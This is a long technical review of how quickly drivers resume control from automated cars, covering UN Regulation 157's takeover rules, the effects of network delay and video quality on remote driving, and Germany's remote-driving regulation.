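Short time budgets can also produce worse driving. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. But takeover quality is harder to measure than takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint found no agreed standard among the 38 indicators in use, which include lane position, sideways acceleration and drivers' own ratings. Some of these indicators conflict. A driver who brakes violently may score well on time-to-collision with the obstacle while frightening the passengers and forcing the car behind to brake.

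The review treats a sufficient time budget as the sum of two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first action to understand the scene and complete the manoeuvre. Across ten experiments in which researchers recommended a time budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so the buffer made up most of the budget.

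These recommendations are less firm than they look. The review lists 11 experiments, with recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, but in eight of them the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one. Testing only 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can show that 7 is better than 4 but not whether it is enough.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows and then get slightly worse. A user who gets a request long before any visible reason for it may take it for a false alarm. The improvement has good support, but the decline is mainly about comfort and efficiency, and the review presents it as a hypothesis for others to measure. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

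Drivers can take much longer to resume control when they can choose their moment than in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent handovers. Wang and Zhou report that the times in that study ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. In the urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

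A person who took 25.7 seconds did not necessarily need that long. But the urgent figure is no better as a general measure of the time people need, because it reflects how fast they act under pressure rather than how long they take to prepare properly. For a motorway exit planned since the start of the trip, the self-paced times are the better guide. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the whole distribution of times, since an average does not show how many people would need longer than a fixed time budget allows.

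### Comparing level 2 with level 3

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. This difference of 0.66 seconds does not show that level 2 drivers are safer.

Level 3 studies more often gave people a request, a non-driving task and a longer time budget than level 2 studies did, as the definition of level 3 suggests. The regression model adjusts for several of these differences and still puts the level 2 response time about half a second lower, but it cannot correct for the fact that the two times measure different things. Without a request, the response time includes the time the driver takes to realise that the system has missed the hazard, whereas with a request, timing starts at an alarm that may come well before any danger. A 2.1-second response to an unannounced failure can therefore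 be too late, while a 2.8-second response to a ten-second warning leaves more than seven seconds.

Even studies of the same level of automation are hard to compare. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) grouped 36 simulator studies by their experimental conditions. Simple experiments in basic simulators, without a non-driving task, had shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. Only eight of the 36 studies reported a crash rate.

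Figures from real cars are different again. The review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an overall average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. Test cars normally have safety operators at the wheel, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading a book would take over.

### The slowest users

The slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. Takeover times are right-skewed because they can't fall below zero but are very long for some people. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve, has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their set of study averages better than a normal distribution. Applying it to individual users is an assumption, made here to illustrate how common very slow responses could be.

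Suppose takeover times have a mean m of 3 seconds and a standard deviation s of 1.5 seconds. The two parameters of the lognormal distribution are

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.099 − 0.112 = 0.987

The median is e^μ, or about 2.7 seconds. The 99th percentile, which only one takeover in a hundred exceeds, is

e^(μ + 2.326σ) ≈ 8 seconds

A takeover time of 10 seconds is (ln 10 − 0.987)/0.472, or about 2.8, standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, and about 0.3% of takeovers are slower. A commuter who received two requests on each of 225 working days would take longer than 10 seconds to respond about once a year.

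The assumed spread is realistic in one respect, because it makes the mean 1.12 times the median, and Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.123 in 14 studies that reported both figures. The share of takeovers longer than 10 seconds depends heavily on the choice of curve, and also on the spread. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put fewer than two takeovers in a million above 10 seconds. Keeping the assumed curve but raising the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 seconds would put about 1.1% above 10 seconds.

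| Takeover time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s (mean) | 50 m | 108 m |
| 8 s (99th percentile) | 133 m | 289 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |

At 130 km/h, the slowest user in a hundred travels 180 metres further than the average user before touching the controls.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 contains the main international rules for level 3 motorway systems, which it calls automated lane keeping systems. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the first version as mainly a traffic-jam assistant, limited to one lane and 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, but still restricts the system to roads that ban pedestrians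 and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. Delegates are still amending the regulation, but the January 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) concerns which national authorities must be told of a new approval, not takeovers.

The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry. If the user does nothing, the sequence is as follows.

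| Time since request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Keeps driving; shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration; shuts off films and other distractions on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Intensifies the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, braking at up to about 4 m/s² with the hazard lights on |
| At standstill | Switches the system off and keeps the hazard lights on |

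The car stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes and reach somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

For a planned event, such as the user's motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s² adds v²/(2a), or 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, or further if the car brakes more gently. The car may slow down during the wait, which would shorten the distance.

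The regulation is also meant to prevent a user from taking control without looking. Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if the car confirms that the user is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. Deliberate steering can also override the system, but how hard and how long the user must steer depends partly on the same check. The check excludes a user who grabs the wheel while still staring at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and hasn't yet understood what is happening there.

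### Are 10 seconds enough?

The 10 seconds are the minimum wait after the request before the car starts to stop itself. The hazard may be less than 10 seconds away. At 130 km/h, the car's sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. If the sensors can first detect a stationary lorry at that range, no request could give the user 10 seconds' warning.

The ADS must be able to avoid the lorry without relying on the human. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 130 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres to spare, or about half a second. If gentler braking will not avoid a collision, it must make an emergency manoeuvre, whether or not it has asked the human to take over. In many simulator experiments, by contrast, the car reaches the obstacle when the time budget runs out unless the human acts, so their crash rates should not be read as predictions for cars that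 meet this regulation.

Ten seconds looks generous as a limit on the first action for users who are awake. Nearly all the average times in urgent conditions are far shorter, and in the lognormal example only about three users in a thousand miss the limit. The limit is also close to researchers' recommendations for the whole takeover. According to one early review cited by Zhang and colleagues, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. The average takeover time and buffer in the newer review add up to 8.65 seconds. But Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds, and self-paced takeovers can last well over 20 seconds.

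Even if a user is only slow to respond, the car will start braking before they have taken over. This is much better than an uncontrolled car, but a car that slows to a halt in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The stronger warning at four seconds should get some users to take over sooner instead of first finishing a task such as writing an email.

Sleepy users are the hardest case, and the evidence on them is poor. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer than alert people with no other task, but this estimate rests on five or fewer studies. If that delay raised the mean in the lognormal example to 4.19 seconds, and the spread grew in proportion, about 2% of takeovers would exceed 10 seconds, seven times as many as before. The share is probably higher for people who are asleep, because those told to shut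 their eyes in a laboratory may be wide awake, and people woken from real sleep are often groggy for minutes.

The meta-analysis could not examine drowsiness in general because too few studies recorded it. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may be caused by extremely rare delays, such as those of a sleeping driver, and that their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

The regulation deals with sleep mainly by trying to detect it before a request is needed. The car must look for signs that the user is available, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. At least two of these must each have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. In the slowest permitted case, a user falls asleep just after passing the check:

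30 s + 15 s + 10 s = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop

At 130 km/h, the car travels almost two kilometres in that time. The ADS is driving normally for most of it, so the delay matters only if something happens that the ADS cannot handle.

If a sleeping user never wakes, the car comes to a controlled stop. The greater concern is a user who wakes at the eighth second, takes the wheel and looks straight ahead. The car can then accept the takeover and switch off its steering and speed control while the user is still confused and the car is at motorway speed. Ten seconds is therefore a defensible time to wait before stopping the car, but the experiments do not establish that it is long enough for every user who responds to drive well.

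### Predicting who is ready

A fixed minimum gives an alert user and a drowsy one the same amount of time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint argue for adaptive time budgets, in which the car continuously predicts the user's takeover time and adds a suitable buffer. Their review finds wide support for basing this prediction on information about the road and traffic, the automation itself, and the user's hands and feet on the controls. It describes wearable heart-rate sensors as still at an early stage. Its table classes eye-tracking cameras as "emerging", but its text counts them among the inputs that researchers have consistently validated.

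*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that a car should monitor more than its user. In a simulator, drivers faced two hazards, a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash scene, while they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The researchers recorded the drivers' skin conductance, heart-rate variability and activity at the front of the brain, along with their driving.

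The type of hazard had the largest effect. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian, and responded faster and more steadily to the crash. The tasks had less effect, and the body and brain signals varied without a consistent pattern. Even a perfect measure of the driver's state would leave out much of what determines how the takeover goes.

The user's activity can still matter. Conversation and memory work occupy mainly the mind, and the 2019 meta-analysis had already found that mental and auditory tasks did not significantly change takeover time. The tasks that do slow people down involve looking away and holding something, so the experiment is a weak test of how quickly a user holding a phone would take over.

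The distance to an event also limits what prediction can achieve. If an exit is five kilometres ahead, the car can give a slow user an extra 20 seconds. If the car has just detected a fallen load, the distance is fixed, but the car can gain time by slowing down, which the regulation permits during a request. Covering 361 metres takes 10 seconds at 130 km/h and 16 seconds at 80 km/h. For unexpected events, an adaptive system would therefore have to adjust the speed as well as the timing of the request.

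Better data could come from cars already on the road. UN Regulation 157 requires them to record each takeover request and the reason for it, each deactivation and each minimum risk manoeuvre. The timestamps are in whole seconds, which is too coarse to study reactions but precise enough to count how often drivers fail to respond within 10 seconds.

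## Remote driving and transmission delay

A remote driver does the same work as a driver at the wheel, but watches the road on screens and controls the car over a mobile network. This delays both the video the driver sees and the commands the car receives. A person in the driver's seat may need several seconds to take over after a request but then has direct control, whereas a remote driver must cope with the delay for the whole drive.

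### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a remotely driven car. The camera records her in its next frame, up to 33 milliseconds later at 30 frames a second. A computer in the car compresses the frame and sends it over the network. At the control station, another computer may hold the frame briefly to even out gaps between frames before decoding it and showing it on the screen. The driver sees the pedestrian, decides to brake and presses a pedal. The station sends the command back over the network, and the car's computer passes it to the brakes.

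Two teams measured parts of this loop in real cars on public 5G networks. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, used a converted Kia in Luxembourg City with a smartphone as its modem. Prakash, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation*, used a small electric car on a test track.

| Part of the loop | Source | Delay | Type of figure |
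|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | Testouri and colleagues | 28 ms | Round-trip |
| Camera to screen | Testouri and colleagues | 202 ms | One-way |
| Camera to screen | Prakash and colleagues | 173 ms | One-way |
| Command to car | Prakash and colleagues | 33 ms | One-way |
| Command to car, with a reply | Testouri and colleagues | 47 ms | Round-trip |
| Command until the wheels reach the angle | Testouri and colleagues | Up to 750 ms | One-way, including the steering motor |

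Most of the delay between camera and screen arises outside the network, so a faster network would leave much of it in place. In Luxembourg, a test message took about 14 milliseconds to cross the network in each direction, a small part of the 202-millisecond delay. Video frames may take longer than a test message, but the camera, compression, buffering and display probably account for most of the rest.

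The 202 milliseconds is a rough average. Testouri and colleagues filmed two screens side by side, one showing a running clock and the other the same clock through the car's camera. They estimated that this method is accurate to about 50 milliseconds, and single readings ranged from 150 to over 300 milliseconds.

The human adds more delay than the transmission does. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times* (Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues, 2022), people watching clear video from a car took nearly 600 milliseconds to press the brake pedal, even with a foot already resting on it.

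A company could truthfully give the latency of the Luxembourg car as 28, 47 or 202 milliseconds, but none of these figures covers the whole loop. The picture takes 202 milliseconds and the command about 23, for a total of about 225 milliseconds, not counting the time the brakes or the steering motor take to respond.

"Glass-to-glass" delay normally means the one-way delay from the camera's lens to the driver's screen. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) instead uses the term for a round trip, the 413 milliseconds between turning the steering wheel and seeing the result on the screen. The study's simulator was slower than the Luxembourg car, but by less than comparing 413 with 202 milliseconds would suggest.

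### The cost in stopping distance

A remotely driven car's stopping distance is

v(t + d) + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time, d the total round-trip delay and a the deceleration.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a driver in the car who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² travels 13.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, a total of 30 metres. For a remote driver, a total delay of 300 milliseconds adds about 4.2 metres.

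| Speed | Added by 200 ms | Added by 300 ms | Added by 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 2.5 m | 4.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 5.6 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |

The car covers the extra four metres at full speed. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, a driver in the car stops just in time, while a remote driver hits it at about 25 km/h. The remote driver could avoid the collision by travelling at 46 km/h instead of 50. For braking alone, a small reduction in speed makes up for a delay of this size, provided the remote driver reacts as quickly as the one in the car.

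### Why delay makes a car weave

Delay is harder to handle in steering because each correction depends on seeing the result of the last one. Suppose a remote driver notices that the car is 30 centimetres too far left and steers right. The picture doesn't change at first, so she steers further. By the time the screen shows the car in the centre of the lane, the real car has passed the centre and is heading for the right edge. She corrects the other way, again too late, and the car weaves.

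Engineers can analyse this with the crossover model, which Duane McRuer and others developed for aircraft pilots in the 1960s. The model treats the person and the vehicle as a single system that, after a delay, reduces an error at a rate proportional to its size. The constant of proportionality is the crossover frequency, ω, in radians per second. If ω is 2, a car that is 30 centimetres off course moves back at 60 centimetres per second. A driver who corrects more forcefully has a higher ω.

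The phase margin measures how far the corrections are from arriving so late that they add to the swing:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω(h + d)

Here h is the human's delay in seconds, d is the transmission delay, and 57.3 converts radians to degrees. At a margin of 0° the car weaves indefinitely, and below 0° each swing is wider than the last. The table assumes a human delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Transmission delay | Margin with forceful corrections (ω = 2) | Margin with gentle corrections (ω = 1) |
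|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 56° | 73° |
| 200 ms | 33° | 61° |
| 300 ms | 21° | 56° |
| 500 ms | −2° | 44° |

A transmission delay of 300 milliseconds doubles the total delay in this example. The driver can restore the original margin of 56° by making corrections half as forceful, because this halves ω and leaves the product of ω and the total delay unchanged.

Gentle corrections leave the car off course for longer, so the driver also has to slow down. A car pointing 2° off the direction of its lane drifts 48 centimetres sideways in a second at 50 km/h, but only 19 centimetres at 20 km/h. Speed also makes the steering more sensitive, so a hand movement that is gentle at 20 km/h may be forceful at 50 km/h.

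The model describes continuous small corrections to an error the driver can see. Real drivers also look ahead and start turning before a bend, so they depend less on immediate feedback. With practice, they can also learn to wait for the delayed video to show the effect of their steering. The model is therefore better at explaining why delay causes weaving than at predicting the delay at which a particular driver will lose control.

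*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) shows the same mechanism without a human. In a simulator, a remote program steered a car at 30 km/h using delayed video of the lane markings, without compensating for the delay. Each row below represents 30 drives. The added delays are on top of existing delays of about 62 milliseconds for video and up to 10 milliseconds for commands.

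| Added video delay | Added command delay | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

An extra 225 milliseconds of delay impaired driving about as much when it all affected the video (11 completed drives) as when it was split between video and commands (9). This fits the crossover model, in which only the total delay matters. An earlier experiment with unmanned ground vehicles, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite, also found that the direction of the delay made no difference.

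Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of one-way video delay, but the largest drop in completed drives came between 75 and 150 milliseconds of added delay. The program also drove poorly without added delay, when it was at least 2.3 metres off its reference line 5% of the time. These figures do not give a delay limit for human drivers.

### What human drivers can cope with

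In 2019, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulator with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. The tasks included steering around pylons, parking and driving through a double curve. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, an added delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. Driving clearly got worse at 300 milliseconds, especially around the pylons, which required repeated changes of direction. People could often tolerate that delay in simpler or slower tasks.

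The crossover model predicts roughly this. A pylon course requires quick corrections and therefore a high ω. Someone parking can move a little, wait for the picture and move again.

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested a wider range of delays, with seven settings from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Twenty people each drove a simulated double lane change five times at each setting. The researchers conclude that performance holds up to 300 milliseconds and then declines. But steering error was not significantly higher than with no delay until 500 milliseconds, and the increase at 400 could be chance. The data are therefore consistent with a limit of 300 milliseconds for this manoeuvre but do not establish it.

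The paper also reports that people drove faster at the longest delays, as if they had stopped trying to be precise and only wanted to finish. The reported times are inconsistent, however, so it is unclear whether this worrying pattern is real. At 900 milliseconds, the average for all drivers is 3.4 seconds, while the averages for the three groups that make up the sample are all above 5 seconds.

People often fail to notice a delay that affects them. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) compared three simulator experiments (114 participants) with one in which 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely. Most of the simulator participants were not told that the delay changed between laps, and only three of these mentioned a delay. Others blamed the brakes, the steering or their own tiredness. Participants barely noticed delays of 189 or 239 milliseconds, and they could manage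 289 milliseconds after a short learning period, even when a child ran out from behind a bus.

Drivers who did not know about the delay adapted their driving about as well as those who did, but they may still misjudge why control is poor. An operator who blames poor control on tiredness may take a break when they should slow the car or report a connection fault.

### A slower system and a puzzling heartbeat

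Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay and picture quality together. Their 25 participants remotely drove a simulated car past roadworks, a rolling box, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to the system's own delay of 413 milliseconds, to compare round-trip delays of roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. The participants also did one drive with no added delay and the best picture quality.

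With the longer delay, drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often, a sign of the repeated correction that the crossover model describes. Average speed did not change significantly. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 7.55) includes both a reduction of about 30% and a more than sevenfold increase. The lack of a significant effect on crashes is therefore not evidence that the extra delay was safe.

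The high baseline delay also limits the result, because every participant was already driving with more than the 300 milliseconds that caused trouble in the 2019 experiment. Adding another 300 milliseconds left average speed within 2 km/h of the best case when the picture was reasonably good, but this does not show that driving was equally safe.

They report that heart rate and the time between heartbeats were the most sensitive measures of strain, and suggest that a control station could monitor them to detect overload early. The published numbers don't support this. A faster heart rate means less time between beats, but in the results table the longer delay increases both, by 12 beats a minute and 0.13 seconds. The starting heart rate of 66 beats a minute implies 0.91 seconds between beats, but the table gives 0.65. The heartbeat is also faster with the better picture in the table, but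 with the worse picture in the text. The effect may be real, but the figures are too unreliable to base a monitoring system on until the researchers correct them.

The participants' own ratings on the NASA-TLX are easier to interpret. Mental demand and effort were higher in the worst condition than in the best, but the ratings did not clearly distinguish the conditions in between.

### Constant and varying delay

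Mobile networks delay some video frames more than others. In *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, Liu, Kwak and colleagues drove 22 miles around a university campus while sending video over LTE, the main 4G technology. The round-trip delay averaged 98 milliseconds but ranged from 56 to 358.

Eleven people steered a one-tenth-scale car around an indoor track with no added delay, a simulated LTE delay that varied around 95 milliseconds, or a constant delay of 358 milliseconds.

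| Added delay | Lap time | Lane errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Constant, 358 ms | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Varying, average about 95 ms | 2 times | 3 times |

People drove better with a constant delay than with a varying one that was much shorter on average. With the constant delay, they started too fast and made many errors, then slowed down and eventually drove almost as well as they did without delay. With the varying delay, they could not tell whether a command had taken effect or where the car was, and some began to drive in short bursts, stopping to wait for the picture to update.

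The control station can make the delay constant by holding every frame until it is as old as the slowest frame is likely to be. This improves steering but lengthens the average delay. The driver therefore sees a pedestrian later, which increases the stopping distance given by the formula.

Neumeier and colleagues, by contrast, found that varying delay did not consistently make driving worse. The two experiments' results may differ because the amount and pattern of variation matter, and Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies of small variations also disagreed. The track used by Liu and colleagues had no straight sections and its bends were tighter than road standards recommend, so any uncertainty about the car's position would make driving especially difficult.

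*Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator study, compared a connection with a round-trip delay below 50 milliseconds to a worse one, which had an average delay of 300 milliseconds, varying by 100 either way, and lost 2% of data packets. With the worse connection, the share of large steering inputs when another car cut in rose from 55% to 76%, and the remote drivers strayed out of their lane more often before the other car appeared. Since the researchers changed the delay, its variation and the packet loss together, the increases cannot be attributed to any one of them. The six remote drivers were members of the research staff.

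### A poor picture also costs time

When a connection weakens, the car has to compress its video more heavily to keep streaming, which makes the picture blurred and blocky. Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much this slows a driver. They used a real test vehicle to record videos of a ball rolling onto the road from behind an obstruction. Each of 34 people watched at five levels of compression and braked when they saw the ball.

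| Picture | Average reaction time | Extra distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Two best settings | 574–578 ms | – |
| Middle setting | 607 ms | About 0.4 m |
| Second worst | 729 ms | 2.1 m |
| Worst | 939 ms | 5.0 m |

The worst picture quality added more distance than a transmission delay of 300 milliseconds. Compressing video more heavily to deliver it sooner could therefore increase the driver's reaction time by more than it reduces transmission time. Moderate compression did little harm, since reaction time at the middle setting was not significantly longer than at the best settings. People noticed the loss of quality at the middle setting even though it did not slow them significantly, so an operator's complaint about the picture could be a useful early warning.

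The participants were only watching for a reason to brake, so their reaction times are probably shorter than those of someone who is also steering. In a blurred picture, a moving ball may also be easier to spot than a stationary object. One participant did not react to a video with the worst picture, and the researchers left that case out of the average. The differences between settings are more reliable than the reaction times themselves.

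### A remote driver who was reading

Some remote drivers will spend much of their time waiting for an automated vehicle to request intervention. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) describes a study of this situation with a 40-tonne level 4 lorry and a 5G control station. The drivers took an average of 5.3 seconds longer to react to a request when they had been reading than when they had been monitoring the vehicle. After reading, they also took 4.2 seconds longer to make decisions such as whether the lorry should go.

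At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 74 metres in 5.3 seconds, nearly 18 times the 4.2 metres it covers during a network delay of 300 milliseconds. Letting staff read between calls is therefore a bigger problem for an operating company than the 50 milliseconds of video delay it might spend heavily to remove.

The figure is also much larger than the effect of similar tasks inside a car, where a visual task with the hands free typically added about 0.3 seconds. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers timed, since the lead author describes the remote delay as extended "motor readiness time". A remote driver also has to build a picture of the traffic from screens alone. The university's announcement does not give the number of participants, so the precision of the average is unknown.

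A level 4 lorry should be able to stop safely without help, in which case a slow response holds up traffic but does not make the lorry travel another 74 metres. The finding matters most for level 3 vehicles that rely on a remote person as the fallback.

Continuous remote driving, by contrast, can exhaust the driver. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 working remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four. In the survey, 69% found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and none found it less stressful. Most never drove remotely for more than two hours at a time. The drivers interviewed said they never felt disengaged, but they described eye strain, headaches and exhaustion. A company that wants one person to wait for calls and then drive may have to guard against both inattention and exhaustion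 in the same shift.

### Predicting the picture or sending a path

A predictive display shows the driver an estimate of where the car is now. The control station calculates this from the car's position when the camera recorded the latest frame, its speed, and the steering commands the car has received or will soon receive. It draws the estimated position over the delayed video, so the driver can steer to correct it without waiting for the video to catch up.

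The prediction's accuracy depends on the mathematical model of the car, which may not account for a slippery surface or a crosswind. The prediction also covers only the car's own movement, so it does not include a child who has run into the road since the camera recorded the latest frame. A predictive display can therefore reduce weaving but cannot recover the stopping distance lost to the delay.

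Another approach is to send the car a path instead of steering commands. In the system built by Prakash and colleagues, the driver still turns a steering wheel, but the control station converts each movement into a position and direction that the car should reach shortly. A computer in the car works out how to steer and how fast to go. Because the car itself makes the rapid corrections that keep it on course, network delay no longer affects them.

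The station allows for the delay by placing each target at a distance of

v(0.8 + d)

ahead of the position shown in the video, where d is the round-trip delay in seconds. At 10 km/h and a delay of 0.206 seconds, this is 2.8 metres. The car covers 0.6 metres before the target arrives, which leaves 2.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds of driving, for its computer to plan. If the bend is too tight for the steering motor at the current speed, the computer slows the car down. The car does not take over the job of watching for hazards, so this is still remote driving and not remote assistance.

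Four people tested the system on a course with a corner, a double lane change and a slalom, driving three laps at 10 km/h with each method.

| Section | Reduction in average path error compared with direct control |
|---|---|
| Corner | 20 cm |
| Double lane change | 8 cm |
| Slalom | 41 cm |

All three reductions were statistically significant. The predictive display, which used the classic Smith predictor, did not significantly reduce error in any section. All four drivers considered it unsafe to try 13 km/h with direct control or the predictive display, but one further trial at that speed with the path system succeeded.

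Everyone drove with direct control first, then the predictive display and finally the path system, so practice favoured the path system. Prakash and colleagues wrongly describe this order as conservative. They argue more convincingly that practice alone should also have helped the predictive display, which came second but did not improve on direct control. With four drivers and such low speeds, the results make the path system promising but do not show that it works in traffic. They also do not show that predictive displays fail in general, and Hardin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar display improved lane keeping and lowered workload.

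### Limiting the speed

Reducing speed is the simplest remedy and helps with both braking and steering. Testouri and colleagues concluded that their car was safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h, because of the video delay and the slow steering response. They inferred this limit from the measured delays and did not test how well people drove at different speeds.

According to Hardin and colleagues, working remote drivers normally stay below 35 mph (56 km/h), which is enough to keep up with city traffic, and drive more defensively than they would from inside the vehicle. The drivers recommend a speed cap that the vehicle adjusts automatically as network quality changes. One said that a 4G connection was unsuitable for motorway speeds.

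A speed cap cannot help if the connection fails altogether. The vehicles then carry out an emergency manoeuvre by themselves, and drivers described feeling powerless until the connection returned. Some companies' systems would need a backup connection, since 5G coverage can have blackspots.

### Is there a safe threshold?

Published limits on latency vary widely. In their survey of the literature, Jernberg and Andersson found claims that anything above 170 milliseconds is harmful, that up to 250 is tolerable, that a skilled operator can manage 300, and that 500 is acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Researchers agree only that continuous driving becomes impossible above about 700 milliseconds.

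Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure delay. A reported delay of 300 milliseconds may be the total, or it may be added to a system that already has a delay of 413 milliseconds. Even with consistent measurements, the limit would depend on the speed, the task, how much the delay varies, the picture quality and the driver's experience. The working drivers estimated that they needed anywhere from one or two drives to a couple of months to get used to the delay, so laboratory participants with a few minutes of practice may do worse than professionals. Even so, professionals still describe latency as one of their main difficulties.

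A fixed limit has some practical value because an operating company needs a clear rule for when a car must slow down or stop. A total delay of 300 milliseconds is a reasonable threshold for caution, since driving has deteriorated at about that level in demanding tasks. However, the evidence does not justify treating any shorter delay as safe. For example, a car with a delay of 250 milliseconds may be easy to park but dangerous to drive at 100 km/h.

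A limit on the distance travelled during the delay would make more sense. If a company allowed two metres, for example, the maximum speed would be 36 km/h with a delay of 200 milliseconds, 24 km/h at 300 and 14 km/h at 500. Distance also suits steering at low speed, because a car's path then depends mainly on how far it rolls with its wheels at a given angle. A real limit would have to be stricter near a school than in an empty freight yard.

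### Rules for remote driving

Germany's remote-driving regulation, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), defines *Fahrtverzug* as the number of metres that a remotely driven vehicle travels without the driver's control because of latency. The regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

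A company needs two approvals. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve each vehicle together with its remote-driving equipment, and the responsible state authority must approve the operating area. The authorities can attach conditions, such as a speed limit, restrictions in bad weather or a safety operator in the vehicle for an initial period. If the connection fails or lags, the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself, for example by braking and switching on its hazard lights.

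The remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver whenever they are controlling it or are supposed to be. They must be in Germany, be at least 21 years old, be employed by the vehicle's keeper and have held a suitable licence for at least three years. Their training must cover the causes and effects of latency, how to compensate for it, workload, situation awareness and the sickness that screens can cause. According to CMS, they may monitor several vehicles but drive only one at a time, and the normal limits on driving hours apply. The keeper is liable for accidents even when not at fault.

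This arrangement makes the driver responsible for handling a delay that they did not create and may not notice. The requirement for the vehicle to respond to a lagging connection is therefore an important safeguard, because it does not depend on the driver noticing the delay. Remote drivers already worry about legal responsibility. One told Hardin and colleagues that if a technical failure in the United States led to a death, "I'll be the one going to jail".

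British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle, according to a Law Commission report that Hardin and colleagues cite. The commission suggested that remote drivers should work in the same country as their vehicles, and recommended special training, health checks and frequent breaks. The drivers in the survey said that companies had no common training standard and did not share their procedures.

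Germany's trial should produce some of the evidence that the simulator studies lack. Each vehicle keeper must commission independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers, and whether the rules are appropriate. The authorities receive interim reports every year and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first final reports are unlikely before the end of 2028.

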